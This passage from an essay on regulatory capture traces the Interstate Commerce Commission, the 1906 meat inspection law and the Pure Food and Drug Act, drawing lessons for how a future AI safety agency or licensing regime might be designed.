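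*The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation* (Poole and Rosenthal, 1993) analysed every House roll call on railroad regulation from 1878 to 1887. It placed members on a general left-right scale based on their votes on all subjects, then tested whether the scale predicted railroad votes better than the economic data did. On the three closest votes of the Congress that passed the Act, the economic data correctly predicted 73% to 81% of members' choices. The general scale correctly predicted 91% to 94%, and combining the two barely improved on that.

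Southern members accounted for much of the difference. Members from the former Confederacy supported Reagan's bill over Cullom's by 57 to 4, and without their votes it would have lost. Earlier writers had concentrated on shippers along the lines from Chicago to the east coast, as had the debates in Congress. Poole and Rosenthal suggest that speakers said little about the South because its members needed no persuading. Northern investors controlled a growing share of the South's railroads, and Kolko himself thought the southern pool was the only successful one of the decade.

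These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that railroads obtained the law. Representatives of districts where railroads earned high returns were less likely to vote for the final Act, even after allowing for their general politics. However, the two voting studies conflict less than they appear to. Poole and Rosenthal acknowledge that a member's left-right score partly reflects constituents' economic interests, so the scale may have captured broad regional interests that Gilligan's team left out.

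### Who gained from it

An industry can benefit from a law it did not write. Paul MacAvoy made that case in *The Economic Effects of Regulation* (1965), a study of the railroads between Chicago and the Atlantic coast. He found that the railroads kept to their agreed rates more closely after 1887 and attributed this to the commission. Richard Zerbe disputed his statistics, and Thomas Ulen disputed his explanation, arguing that strong demand for rail transport in those years could have made private agreements easier to keep.

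Several economists have studied share prices, which reflect the profits investors expect. If railroad shares rise more than the rest of the market on news of a law, investors probably think the law will help railroads. Prager (1989), in *Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation*, found that the Act raised railroad share prices and that court decisions cutting the commission's powers in the 1890s lowered them. Prager took this as support for the view that railroads welcomed regulation because it helped them enforce cartel-like agreements.

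Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1987), in *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, also found gains but proposed a different cause, the long-and-short-haul clause. They modelled a railroad with a monopoly over towns along its line and rivals on the through route. Before the Act, the railroad charged more for the short haul than for the long haul. The clause forced the two prices together, which changed how much the railroad stood to gain from a price cut.

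Suppose a railroad charges everyone $8 a ton and carries 120 tons for the towns and 150 tons on the through route. Cutting the through rate to $7 attracts another 30 tons, so revenue on that route rises from $1,200 to $1,260. Without the clause, the railroad makes the cut if the extra freight costs little to carry. With the clause, it would also have to charge the towns $7 and would lose $120 from them, so it keeps the through rate at $8. Its rivals face the same calculation. Long-haul prices can therefore rise without any secret agreement, while the towns pay less than they did when the railroad could charge them separately.

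Gilligan and colleagues tested this with monthly share prices from 1884 to 1888. They looked for unusual changes around the *Wabash* decision and in April and May 1887, when the commission started work. Over the two periods, shares in coal companies, which shipped over short distances, gained 15.8%. Southern railroads gained 13.1% and the lines between Chicago and the east coast gained 11.0%, but lines in Iowa gained only 2.3% and those further west 4.6%.

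If the Act mainly propped up failing cartels, the railroads with the worst price wars should have gained most. But the southern lines, which already had an effective pool, gained more than any other group, while the Iowa and western lines fought frequent price wars and gained little. The result for the Chicago lines fits the cartel explanation better, because their agreements had often collapsed. Five groups of railroads are too few to settle the matter. Gilligan's team later found that the commission's first rulings on the long-and-short-haul clause had reduced some of the railroads' gains, which weakens the team's own explanation.

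The dates are also a problem, because *Wabash* both brought federal regulation closer and freed railroads from state laws they disliked. Investors could have welcomed the ruling for the second reason alone, and ten percentage points of the southern railroads' gain came in the *Wabash* period. Binder (1985), in *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data*, studied twenty major regulatory changes since 1887 and found that tests of this type had surprisingly little power to detect their effects, because investors had usually anticipated the announcements.

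Blonigen and Cristea (2013), in *The Effects of the Interstate Commerce Act on Transport Costs*, used wheat prices rather than share prices. The gap between wheat prices in two cities roughly reflects the cost of moving wheat between them, so they compared gaps among American cities before and after the Act, with European cities as a control group. Transport costs became much less volatile but did not change on average. Blonigen and Cristea infer that the Act helped stabilise cartel prices after a period of price wars. Public price lists and a ten-day wait before increases might also have steadied rates without a cartel, and steadier rates at the same average cost would have suited many shippers too.

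The early evidence fits a bargain between railroads and shippers better than it fits capture. It suggests that some railroads benefited, but the evidence that they did so at shippers' expense is much weaker. Short-haul rates, which had caused the most anger, fell.

### From defeat in court to control over rates

The commission's legal powers soon proved smaller than its supporters had hoped. In *125 Years Since the Interstate Commerce Act*, a symposium by Kearney, Speta and colleagues, the legal historian James Ely describes two Supreme Court defeats in 1897. In one, a case about the Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific Railway, the commission argued that its power to reject an unreasonable rate implied a power to set a reasonable one. The Court disagreed and said that only Congress could grant such a power.

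In the *Alabama Midland* case, the Court let railroads present new evidence when the commission asked judges to enforce an order. A company could hold back its best evidence during the commission's hearing and produce it in court, which made the hearing much less important. The Court also accepted that competition could make the circumstances of two shipments different. After that, railroads could largely decide for themselves when the long-and-short-haul clause applied.

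The railroads also lost a case in 1897. In *Trans-Missouri*, the Court held that the Sherman Act, the antitrust law of 1890, applied to associations through which railroads set rates together. If the commission had been protecting a railroad cartel, both the commission and the cartel suffered setbacks that year.

By 1903, the commission was complaining in its report that it had "no power to determine what rate is reasonable". It could investigate and publish its findings, much like the Massachusetts railroad board that Charles Francis Adams Jr. had led from 1869. Adams thought publicity was enough, and in Massachusetts it often was, because the legislature usually followed the board's recommendations. But Congress left the ICC's powers largely unchanged for years after the commission's defeats. A federal AI testing body that could only publish its findings would also depend on Congress to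 act on them.

Richard Olney's 1892 letter, in which he advised keeping and using the commission, is good evidence of what one well-connected railroad lawyer intended. Ely largely agrees with Olney's description of the early commission. But the commission was weak because judges distrusted administrative agencies and Congress did not respond, and the letter does not show that railroads caused the judges' distrust or Congress's inaction. Investors may have disagreed with Olney, if Prager is right that railroad shares fell when the courts weakened the commission.

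Congress then strengthened the commission in three steps. The Elkins Act of 1903 tightened the ban on rebates. Railroads had reason to welcome this because large shippers, such as oil refiners, had been demanding discounts. Federico and Sharp think the act may have reduced competition. The Hepburn Act of 1906 let the commission set a maximum rate after a shipper complained, without waiting for a court. The Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 let the commission stop a rate increase before shippers had to pay it, so railroads had to justify increases in advance.

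The commissioners' outlook changed too. Economists had not agreed on when a railroad could fairly charge different customers different prices, and an article in Regulation (2015) argues that new commissioners were therefore enough to make the commission harsher on the practice. The ban on owning railroad shares had kept out people with an obvious conflict of interest, but it could not control which economic theory the remaining candidates believed.

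Railroads asked for a general rate increase in the summer of 1910. The commission refused, and it turned down further requests in 1913, 1915 and 1917 with limited exceptions. Wages and the price of materials rose during the First World War, but rates hardly moved. After adjusting for inflation, rates were 40% lower in 1917 than in 1913.

Mullin (2000) found in *Railroad Revisionists Revisited* that several of the refusals caused significant falls in railroad shares. The shares rose sharply when the federal government took over the railroads in December 1917, which suggests that investors preferred government operation to the commission's regulation. An agency under the railroads' control would hardly have refused them higher rates for seven years, in some of the industry's most expensive disputes.

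In *Enterprise Denied* (1971), the historian Albro Martin argued that the refusals deprived the railroads of the investment they needed and led to their long decline. Shippers paid less at first but may have ended up with a worse rail network. If Martin is right, the commission served the public badly even though it resisted the industry. An AI agency could make a comparable mistake by blocking every new model, including ones that would make computer systems or medicines safer.

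### The guarantee of 1920

When the government returned the railroads to private ownership in 1920, Congress wanted investors to come back. The Transportation Act of 1920 allowed pooling with the commission's approval and let the commission exempt railroads from antitrust law. Railroads now needed the commission's permission to build new lines. Most important, the commission could set minimum as well as maximum rates, and it had to aim for a "fair return" of about 5.5% on the capital invested in the industry as a whole.

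President Woodrow Wilson signed the Act. *Discovering Patterns in Regulatory History* (Eisner, 1994) recounts his warning during the 1912 campaign that if the government supervised large corporations instead of breaking up monopolies, the corporations would need to "capture the government" to keep its supervision loose.

The same officials could now set both maximum rates, which protect customers from a railroad, and minimum rates, which protect one railroad from another. The fair-return rule pushed them to favor the railroads. Congress did place one limit on the railroads' gains by requiring any company that earned more than 6% to give up half of the excess.

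Federico and Sharp measured the effect by comparing rates with productivity, the amount of transport the railroads produced from a given amount of labour and capital. In a competitive market, prices tend to fall as productivity rises. Between 1889 and 1920, a 1% rise in productivity went with a 1.19% fall in real rates, so customers received almost all the benefit. Between 1921 and 1953, the same rise went with a fall of only 0.48%, and for 1920 to 1940 they found almost no relationship. During the 1920s, productivity rose by about 15%, but the railroads' real revenue for moving a ton one mile rose by 40%.

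Farmers were among those hurt by the policy. Before the war, prices for the same crop in different states had been moving closer together as transport became cheaper. That stopped in the 1920s, and price gaps widened sharply in the early 1930s. Federico and Sharp conclude that the policy benefited railroad companies in the 1920s and their workers in the 1930s, at the expense of farmers and consumers.

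Some of this was bad timing. In 1920 the commission approved an increase of about a third in interstate rates because federal subsidies were about to end. Prices across the economy then collapsed, so the fixed rates became much more expensive in real terms. Sending grain by rail from Chicago to New York cost 6.7% of the grain's Chicago price in June 1920 and 22.5% in November 1921. After shippers protested, the commission cut rates by about 10%, and from 1922 it mostly left them there. It rejected shippers' requests for lower rates and refused the increases that railroads sought in 1925 and 1931.

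American Heritage objects to the word "capture" for relationships like this one, because the interests of an industry and the public are seldom either opposed or identical. The objection is fair for the 1920s. Congress had told the commission to keep the railroads profitable, and commissioners who did so were following instructions, however poor. Anyone arguing for capture would have to look at how Congress came to give those instructions.

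### Licences for truckers

By the early 1930s, trucks were taking traffic from the railroads, especially livestock and perishable food. The commission could control what a railroad charged but not what a truck charged for the same trip, and the Depression had left the trucking industry in crisis. Joseph Eastman, a long-serving commissioner who had become the government's transport coordinator, lobbied successfully to extend the commission's authority. Congress added trucking in 1935 and much water transport in 1940.

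The Motor Carrier Act of 1935 gave the commission control over entry into trucking. Companies already operating in June 1935 could get a licence based on their existing business. A new company had to show that its service would meet "public convenience and necessity", and established truckers could appear at the hearing to argue that they already met the need. Licences often specified which goods a company could carry and on which routes.

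The usual economic argument for regulating rates was much weaker for trucking than for railroads. A railroad may be a natural monopoly, but anyone with a truck and a driver could have entered trucking without building a road. The commission nevertheless tried to keep truck, rail and water rates in roughly constant proportion to one another, which prevented the cheapest type of transport from passing on all its savings. In 1948, Congress exempted approved joint rate-setting by railroads and truckers from antitrust law, overriding President Truman's veto. Established trucking companies were then protected from newcomers and free to set prices together, which was much of what Fink had wanted for railroads in 1876.

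The 1935 Act exempted trucks carrying unprocessed farm products, which made it possible to test how regulation affected trucking costs. In the 1950s, courts extended the exemption to dressed poultry, and Agriculture Department researchers found that the cost of trucking it then fell by about a third. The roads and trucks had not changed, so the end of regulation probably caused most of the drop.

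A company that wanted to enter a market could often buy a licence from an existing holder. The economist Thomas Gale Moore estimated in *The Beneficiaries of Trucking Regulation* (1978) that the licences were together worth roughly $2 billion to $3 billion in the early 1970s. They would have been worthless if anyone could enter the market, so their value came from keeping competitors out. Unionised drivers shared the gains through higher wages. Moore's estimate relies on sale prices for a limited number of licences, but the fact that companies paid for them at all is strong evidence that the commission was protecting incumbents.

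### Deregulation and abolition

Regulation had become a burden for railroads as well. Before 1980, a railroad that wanted to charge less for traffic that was cheaper to handle had to prove the cost difference to the commission under court-like rules of evidence, as Regulation (1987) explains. According to a history from the Cato Institute, which favours deregulation, regulation had become a major cause of the railroads' troubles by the 1940s and 1950s, but serious reform did not come until the crisis of the 1970s.

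In 1980, Congress removed most controls on railroad rates through the Staggers Act and made entry into trucking much easier through a new Motor Carrier Act. The main trucking association and the drivers' union opposed the trucking reform, as one would expect if the old rules had protected them. The commission had protected incumbents for forty years, but it had already begun to end that protection in the late 1970s by admitting more newcomers.

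Licence values collapsed almost immediately. In December 1980, the body that sets American accounting standards told trucking companies to write off the cost of their interstate licences. Moore later reported that real rates for full truckloads fell by about 25% between 1977 and 1982, and that the number of licensed truckers more than doubled during the 1980s, to over 40,000. Many established firms went bankrupt.

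Truckers still had to file official rates, and the law required customers to pay them even if the trucker had agreed to a lower price. When truckers went bankrupt, their trustees sued customers for the difference between the two. Kearney and colleagues recount how the commission tried to stop these suits and how the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1990, because the statute still required everyone to pay the filed rate. A rule adopted in 1887 to prevent secret favours for large shippers now left customers owing more than they had agreed to pay.

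Railroad rates fell substantially in real terms after 1980, although the largest railroads merged and few new ones appeared. Economists disagree about how much of the fall came from deregulation. *The Costs of Price Regulation* found that deregulation had not lowered rates and put the annual cost of regulation at only about $90 million, far below earlier estimates. That result is sensitive to the date chosen for the start of deregulation, because the Staggers Act became law in October 1980 and the commission needed many months to carry it out. The evidence against regulation is stronger for trucking, where entry was the main issue.

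Congress abolished the ICC at the end of 1995 and gave its remaining duties to a smaller body, the Surface Transportation Board.

### Was the commission captured from birth?

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture starts from a stated public interest, which for the 1887 Act can fairly be described as protecting shippers from unfair and unreasonable rates. The early commission was too weak to do much toward that aim, but Congress had banned pooling over the railroads' opposition, and the strongest support came from southern members hostile to large corporations. The rise in railroad share prices is the best evidence that the commission was captured from the start, but it is also consistent with a compromise that helped both sides.

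The rate refusals from 1910 to 1917 are a bigger problem for the theory that the commission was captured from birth, because they show it being hard on the railroads as soon as it had effective powers. Olney expected it to grow friendlier to them with age, and Bernstein's life cycle would predict much the same, yet it was harsher after 25 years than after ten. It became protective within a few years, after Congress changed the statute in 1920. The new statute explains such a sudden change better than slow ageing does.

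The claim that capture followed the powers of 1920 fits the dates better, but it needs some qualification for railroads. The commission rejected some of the railroads' requests, falling prices caused part of their gain, and Congress had a defensible reason to attract investment after years of refusals. Trucking from 1935 is stronger evidence of capture. The industry had no natural monopoly to justify the controls, incumbents could contest newcomers' applications, and they fought to keep the system when Congress moved to end it. However, the commission, which wanted more authority, and the railroads, which wanted to restrain a competitor, also helped to bring about trucking regulation.

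The most useful distinction for an AI bill is between checking whether a developer is safe and checking whether the market needs another developer. If any company could get a licence by meeting a published safety standard, the licence would be worth little more than the cost of meeting it. But a licence would be worth billions if existing developers could object to new applicants on the grounds that they already served the market, as truckers could after 1935, and they would have every reason to defend it.

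## Inspectors inside the plant: the 1906 meat law

Federal meat inspectors had a narrower job than the ICC. They checked whether animals were diseased and whether plants were clean, which is closer to what most people want from an AI safety agency. But Gabriel Kolko argued that the big Chicago meatpackers welcomed the 1906 law because it mostly burdened their small competitors.

### Inspection for foreign buyers

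Federal meat inspection began as a response to trade bans. Between 1879 and 1881, Germany and other European countries banned American pork, citing hog cholera and trichinosis, a disease people catch from worms in undercooked meat. *Playing the Defense* (Newman 2024), a history by an economist at the free-market Mises Institute, reports that American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882. The packers hesitated to ask for inspection because they might seem to be admitting that their meat was unsafe. They supported inspection once they saw they could advertise it as a government guarantee.

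In early 1890 the Senate considered a bill that required inspection at the port of export and sixty days in salt for pork. A lobbyist for Armour & Co., one of the largest Chicago packers, persuaded Congress to allow inspection in Chicago and to require it for salted meat only when the importing country did. Germany and other governments objected that the new law did not cover carcasses, so Congress passed a second law in March 1891. It required inspection before and after slaughter for exported meat and offered the same inspection to packers who sold across state lines. Taxpayers paid for the inspections. Exports recovered from $59 million in 1889 to $114 million in 1900.

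Inspected packers could charge slightly more for their meat, but they bore the loss when an inspector condemned a diseased animal that an uninspected rival could have sold. Newman reports that some Chicago packers secretly sold condemned meat to Americans until Congress set penalties for this in 1895. The large packers thus had a reason to want all packers inspected long before 1906.

### The small slaughterers' campaign

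The Chicago companies' competitors wanted regulation too. Refrigerated railcars allowed the companies to slaughter cattle in the Midwest and ship only the meat, which cost much less than shipping live animals to eastern butchers. In 1889 local butchers lobbied twenty state legislatures to require inspection of live animals before slaughter. An inspector in New York could not examine cattle that had been slaughtered in Chicago, so the rule would have shut out Chicago beef.

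*The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection* (Libecap, 1991) traces the Sherman Act of 1890 and the 1891 inspection law to the conflict between the large Chicago meatpackers and two groups, local slaughterhouses and farmers. The slaughterhouses were losing business to cheap refrigerated beef, and the farmers feared the power of the few large companies that bought their cattle. According to *Understanding the Rise of Regulation during the Progressive Era* (Law, 2024), the slaughterhouses hoped inspection would support their claim that Chicago beef was unwholesome, while the farmers hoped it would show that their cattle were healthy.

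On this account, small firms used the government against large ones, which is nearly the reverse of Kolko's story. Libecap also found "no evidence of a major health issue at that time over beef consumption", according to a passage from his study quoted in Mises Wiki's *Meat packing*. He reasoned that packers with so much money invested in plants would not risk their reputations by selling bad meat. But few buyers could trace an illness to its source, so packers' concern for their reputations gave buyers little protection. The secret sales of condemned meat are also evidence against his argument.

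### Five months in 1906

Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, published in February 1906, described diseased animals and poisoned rats going into food at the Chicago plants. Meat sales fell. President Theodore Roosevelt asked the Department of Agriculture to investigate, and its officials accused Sinclair of "willful and deliberate misrepresentations of fact". They found no sign that packers had processed poisoned rats into food. But Sinclair had accused the department's own inspectors of overlooking disease, so the officials were partly judging their colleagues. An AI agency would have the same conflict of interest if it investigated an accident with a model it had cleared, which is a good reason to have someone else investigate.

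Roosevelt also sent Charles Neill, the labour commissioner, and James Reynolds, a Treasury official. They reported rotten wooden tables and workers spitting on the same floors where they put meat. Neither man had worked in meatpacking, and Newman thinks both were hostile to big business. The two reports conflict less than the quarrel over them suggested, because a plant can be filthy without its meat making anyone ill.

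In May the Senate passed an amendment by Albert Beveridge of Indiana. It required inspection of all meat in interstate and foreign trade, let the department set sanitary rules, and charged the cost to the packers. In the House, the bill went to an agriculture committee led by James Wadsworth, a rancher. Newman describes Wadsworth and Representative William Lorimer of Chicago, an ally of the packers, drafting a substitute with Louis Swift of Swift & Co. and Thomas Wilson of Morris & Co.

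Wilson told the committee that the packers had "no objection" to any number of inspectors, "provided we do not have to pay for them". He also complained that uninspected companies had "a tremendous advantage" because nobody condemned their animals.

Cattle raisers had often been the packers' opponents, but they helped them oppose an inspection fee because they expected the packers to recover it by paying less for cattle. Oregonian's *Who Shall Pay the Cost?* (1906) reported that members of Congress with ties to stock-raising had begun a campaign to change the Beveridge amendment. The Congressional Record (1906) shows that on 19 June a Wyoming senator read out a telegram from a stock raiser who wanted "rigid inspection" at government expense. A second senator said he had just received ten or twelve more in almost the same words.

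Yet the ranchers wanted a law even if they had to pay for it, because frightened customers had stopped buying beef. One of their spokesmen said that if the cost caused trouble, "we will pay any cost".

Roosevelt attacked the House draft, and Wadsworth gave their correspondence to the press. The Leavenworth Times put the story on its front page on 16 June. Three days later the two sides were close to a deal. The committee would drop a clause that let courts review inspectors' decisions and would let the Civil Service Commission supply the inspectors, while Roosevelt no longer insisted on dates on canned meat (Taranaki Daily News' *American Meat Trade* (1906)). The House passed its substitute that day almost unanimously, although the Democratic leader, John Sharp Williams, still wanted the packers to pay (Morning Oregonian's *Meat Inspection Bill Is Passed* (1906)). The Senate gave way, and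 Roosevelt signed the law and the companion food and drug law on 30 June.

### What the packers won and lost

| Issue | What the packers or their House allies sought | The law as signed | Result for the packers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Federal money instead of a fee on packers | $3 million a year from the Treasury | Won |
| Canned meat | No date on the label | No date required | Won |
| Inspectors' decisions | Review by the courts | No review clause | Lost |
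| Choice of inspectors | Appointment outside the civil service | Civil service inspectors | Lost |
| Inspection after slaughter | The same duty for smaller competitors | Compulsory for all plants selling across state lines | Won, as did the reformers |
| Inspection before slaughter | No clear demand | At the agriculture secretary's discretion | Neither |
| Sanitary rules | "Reasonable" rules, after a visit by accredited experts | Rules written by the department | Mixed |

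Newspapers at the time thought the packers had come out ahead. The Manawatu Herald's *Meat Inspection Bill* (1906) reported the news under the line "Amended to suit the packers" and called them "jubilant". The packers' victory on dates lasted. Beveridge tried again the next year, but a conference committee deleted his amendment (Taranaki Daily News' *American Tinned Meats* (1907)).

But the lack of court review may have mattered more than either of the packers' main victories. A carcass spoils in days. If a packer could have challenged each condemnation in court, an inspector would have had to choose between approving doubtful meat and spending the week before a judge. The ICC was still recovering from judges who had reopened its findings, a problem the meat inspectors avoided.

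Kolko described the large packers as "warm friends of regulation" when it mainly affected their small competitors. That fits Wilson's testimony and Armour's praise for the law once it had passed, but not the packers' fight against the Senate bill. Newman agrees with Kolko that the law ended up favouring the large companies, but finds that the packers never lobbied for a government-enforced cartel in 1906. They were defending themselves against a bill that other people had started, and they changed it enough that they could accept it.

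The evidence supports a modest version of Kolko's claim, that the packers wanted to keep the free inspection they already had and wanted their rivals to face it too. They did not want this law until public anger made some law unavoidable. Their wish to include smaller rivals was not against the public interest, because farmers could sell sick cattle to any plant that escaped inspection.

By Carpenter and Moss's test, the missing date on cans is the best candidate for capture. Buyers would have benefited from knowing the age of the meat, the packers opposed telling them, and Congress sided with the packers twice. Free inspection is harder to classify because ranchers also wanted it and it is unclear which way of paying for inspection was safer.

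### A mark, a budget and a queue

The law required meat to carry a federal mark before it could be sold across state lines, and railroads could not carry unmarked meat out of state. An inspector stayed in the plant during slaughter, examined the carcasses and stamped those that passed. The company had to destroy the rest in the inspector's presence. Inspectors could also check meat products later in processing and refuse the mark to a plant that broke the sanitary rules. The Department of Agriculture could keep a dangerous product from legally leaving the state by withholding the mark, without having to sue anyone. It could also end a company's interstate business by withdrawing the inspector.

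The law relied heavily on inspectors who spent every working day among the employees of the company they were policing. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note that draws lessons for AI from the 1906 laws, identifies this closeness as a persistent risk of capture. It also let inspectors see what a company would have left out of a report. An AI agency with staff inside a laboratory would have the same advantage and the same risk, and could limit the risk by rotating its inspectors between companies.

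Congress funded meat inspection with a fixed sum instead of a fee that would grow with the number of animals, so the money could run out. A House committee had first agreed to $2 million, and Congress settled on $3 million a year, a sum that still appears in the U.S. Code's *Authorization of appropriations*. At first the department received this money each year without a new vote, but from July 1935 Congress made inspection depend on the annual budget (PocketLaw's *Authorization of appropriations*).

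If an inspector costs $1,500 a year, inspection costs 3 cents an animal at a plant that slaughters 50,000 cattle a year and $1.50 at one that slaughters 1,000. A department with a fixed budget can protect far more people by sending its inspector to the large plant, even if it doesn't want to favour large companies.

Newman quotes a trade journal's complaint in September 1906 that when the Department of Agriculture thought a company too small to "warrant the expense of an inspector", it made the company stop its interstate business. Congress had not voted to let the department choose which companies could sell across state lines, but a shortage of free inspections led to that result. If an AI law required a government test before release and the agency could run only five tests a month, its officials would have to decide which developers' models waited. Charging developers for the tests would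 ease the shortage, but the fees that drug companies pay their regulator have raised the worry that an agency will come to depend on the companies that fund it.

### Small plants, prices and exports

The sanitary rules also imposed fixed compliance costs, which were harder for small plants to bear. A packer told investigators in 1910 that smaller companies had to rebuild and buy separate machinery for products they had made on one machine, while the large Chicago plants needed fewer changes.

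The number of companies the law drove out is uncertain. Newman reports that the number of interstate packers fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910, but his source is a trade journal's report of industry testimony, and a company that gave up interstate sales might still have traded within its own state. The industry's estimate that the law added three to five cents a pound to the price of meat, about a quarter of the total, is also suspect, because packers were then explaining high prices to an angry public.

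The large packers' market share is a steadier measure. Their share of federally inspected slaughter rose from 60% in 1908 to 69% in 1919, then fell to 58% by 1929 as refrigerated trucks and grocery chains helped smaller competitors. The inspection law was in force throughout. If the law was a barrier to entry, smaller firms could overcome it with better technology, which they could not do with the ICC's trucking licences.

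Foreign buyers were slow to return, and meat exports fell from $115 million in 1906 to $68 million in 1914, recovering only with wartime demand. Nobody counted the illnesses that inspection prevented. Newman accepts that federal regulation improved the quality of meat, but he thinks that home freezers and slaughterhouses closer to the farm would have reduced the danger anyway. Inspectors looking at a carcass could find tumours and abscesses but not bacteria such as salmonella.

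The law also had a large gap, because it did not cover meat that a company slaughtered and sold within one state. Some states inspected such meat badly or not at all. Congress closed most of the gap in the Wholesome Meat Act of 1967, which required states to run programmes at least equal to the federal one or let federal inspectors do the work. Until then, a packer could avoid federal inspection by operating within one state. An AI developer whose model is available online everywhere hardly has that option.

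### The case that the bureau served the public

The inspectors worked for the Bureau of Animal Industry, a branch of the Department of Agriculture that Congress had created in 1884 to control livestock disease. In *The Origins of Economic Regulation in the United States*, Olmstead and Rhode (2019) find little evidence that industry captured the bureau before the Second World War. They suggest that the bureau more often captured the industries, by convincing business leaders that disease control was profitable.

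Olmstead and Rhode show that the Chicago packers and stockyards led the opposition to the bureau and organised to "Kill the Bill". Newman, though critical of the bureau, agrees that the Chicago interests fought it. This contradicts Mises Wire, which attributes the bureau to pressure from the large meatpackers.

The bureau's first big test came in 1886, when a contagious lung disease of cattle appeared in Chicago. Many in the beef trade denied that it existed. The governor of Illinois resisted federal help for months, until the department threatened to quarantine the whole state. In May 1887 the department shut down the cattle trade in Cook County, which includes Chicago, but exempted cattle passing through the stockyards from elsewhere. By 1892 the disease was gone from the United States, at a federal cost of about $1.5 million. A captured agency would have given way in this conflict, but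 the bureau's only concession was the exemption for the stockyards.

Regulators later took on tuberculosis in cattle, which people could catch through milk. In *The "Tuberculous Cattle Trust"*, Olmstead and Rhode (2004) describe a dealer who exposed thousands of dairy herds and families to the disease, and they conclude that the regulation arose from genuine health concerns. Federal and state agents eventually ordered the slaughter of more than four million cattle, despite riots in Iowa. Law cites Olmstead and Rhode's estimates that eliminating Texas fever, a cattle disease spread by ticks, returned between $9 and $20 for each dollar spent, and eliminating foot-and-mouth disease as much as $40.

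The bureau did better than the early ICC because the law required its chief to be a scientist and its research changed what courts would allow. In 1889 the Supreme Court cited the bureau's reports when it upheld an Iowa law on cattle from Texas. The bureau also gained supporters, since farmers whose herds it had cleared of a disease wanted strict rules to keep the disease out. Huntington's theory that an agency needs outside defenders explains this well. An AI agency could look for similar allies among hospitals, banks and other organisations that an unsafe model would harm.

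Lamoreaux and Coclanis (2019), in *Roundtable Review*, call Olmstead and Rhode's book on the bureau "unabashedly upbeat" about regulation and note that officials condemned private property without compensation. The measured benefits come from controlling disease on farms, where ranchers and the public mostly wanted the same thing in the end. Those benefits don't show how strict the bureau was inside a packing plant.

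### Promoting meat and policing it

Besides inspecting meat, the Department of Agriculture has always had the job of helping farmers and packers sell their products. The two jobs were compatible in 1891, when inspection was a way to win back foreign customers, but they conflict when a safety warning would hurt sales.

In 2004 Creekstone Farms, a small Kansas packer, asked to test all its cattle for mad cow disease so that it could sell to Japan again. The Department of Agriculture refused to let it buy the test kits, arguing that the tests could not reliably detect the disease in young cattle and would give false assurance. Larger packers opposed Creekstone's plan because they expected customers to demand the same expensive tests from them. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2008. The department's scientific argument was reasonable, but it would have been more credible if the department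 had not also promoted beef.

The department has sometimes been strict with the industry. After bacteria in undercooked hamburgers killed four children in 1993, it banned the strain responsible, *E. coli* O157:H7, from raw ground beef and defeated an industry lawsuit. In 1994 Congress gave meat inspection its own under secretary for food safety, separate from the officials who handle marketing, but both groups still answer to the secretary of agriculture. CAISI is in a similar position inside the Commerce Department, whose purpose is to promote American business. A bill that gave CAISI power over developers would need to address that conflict.

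When the department did try to be stricter, its statute limited what it could do. In 1996 it capped the share of raw meat samples that could contain salmonella, at 7.5% for ground beef. Supreme Beef, a Texas company that ground meat from other firms' slaughterhouses, failed three rounds of tests. The department moved to withdraw its inspectors, and the company sued. In *Supreme Beef v. USDA* (2001), a federal appeals court ruled that the law let the department act against insanitary conditions in a plant, but that failing the tests did not prove such conditions, because the salmonella might have arrived in the meat the company bought.

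The department kept testing for salmonella, but it could no longer close a plant merely for failing the tests. An AI law could leave the same gap if it gave an agency authority over a developer's safety procedures but not over the finished model. A developer could follow every required procedure, release a model that failed the agency's tests, and argue in court that the failure broke no rule.

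## Labels, standards and prosecutions: the 1906 food and drug law

Meat inspectors could keep a carcass out of interstate trade by withholding the federal mark. The companion Pure Food and Drug Act gave officials no such power, so anyone could start selling a new food or medicine without permission. If a product broke the law, the government had to find it on the market and then prove the violation in court.

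### A law that worked after the sale

The *Federal Food and Drugs Act of 1906* banned adulterated and misbranded products from interstate trade. A food counted as adulterated if, for example, its maker had replaced part of it with something cheaper, coloured it to hide damage, or added a "deleterious ingredient which may render such article injurious to health". A food or drug counted as misbranded if its label was "false or misleading in any particular". Medicine labels also had to state how much alcohol, cocaine, heroin or other listed substances the package contained.

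The Bureau of Chemistry, a scientific office in the Department of Agriculture, tested samples. When one failed, the department had to offer a hearing before it sent the case to a federal prosecutor. The prosecutor could charge the shipper or ask a judge to seize the goods. The fine for a shipper's first offence was at most $200. After a seizure, the judge could return the goods to an owner who paid the costs and posted a bond not to sell them illegally.

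For many drugs, Congress adopted the standards in two existing reference books, and a seller could depart from them by saying so on the label. It adopted no such standards for food. The bureau that later became the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had been drafting informal food standards since 1903, but FDA's *Part I*, the agency's official history, reports that courts disagreed about how much these counted. A prosecutor might have to prove what jam ought to contain before proving that a particular jar fell short. Congress filled the gap slowly. It defined butter in 1923 and authorized standards for canned food in 1930, according to the amendments printed with FDA's *Federal Food and Drugs Act of 1906*. An AI law that banned "unsafe" models without letting an agency define the word would leave prosecutors with the same problem.

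### Reformers, chemists and rival firms

Members of Congress had introduced nearly 100 food and drug bills since 1879. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) attributes much of the delay before the 1906 law to companies that each wanted a law aimed at a competitor. Corn and hog farmers backed a bill in 1892 because rivals were mixing cottonseed oil into lard, but cottonseed oil producers blocked the bill in the House. Baking powder makers were split between those using cream of tartar and those using cheaper alum, and by 1900 any wording of a bill upset one group or the other.

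Whiskey caused a similar fight. Distillers of straight whiskey in Kentucky, Maryland, Virginia and Pennsylvania were losing sales to cheaper blends from Illinois, Indiana and Ohio, and wanted labels that revealed what was in a blend. The blenders objected that this would give away their recipes. Dairy farmers had already won a similar campaign in 1886, when Congress taxed margarine at two cents a pound and charged each manufacturer $600 a year.

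The American Medical Association also had mixed motives for wanting to restrict patent medicines, the branded remedies that companies sold directly to the public. Many of these medicines were dangerous, but people were also buying them instead of seeing a doctor.

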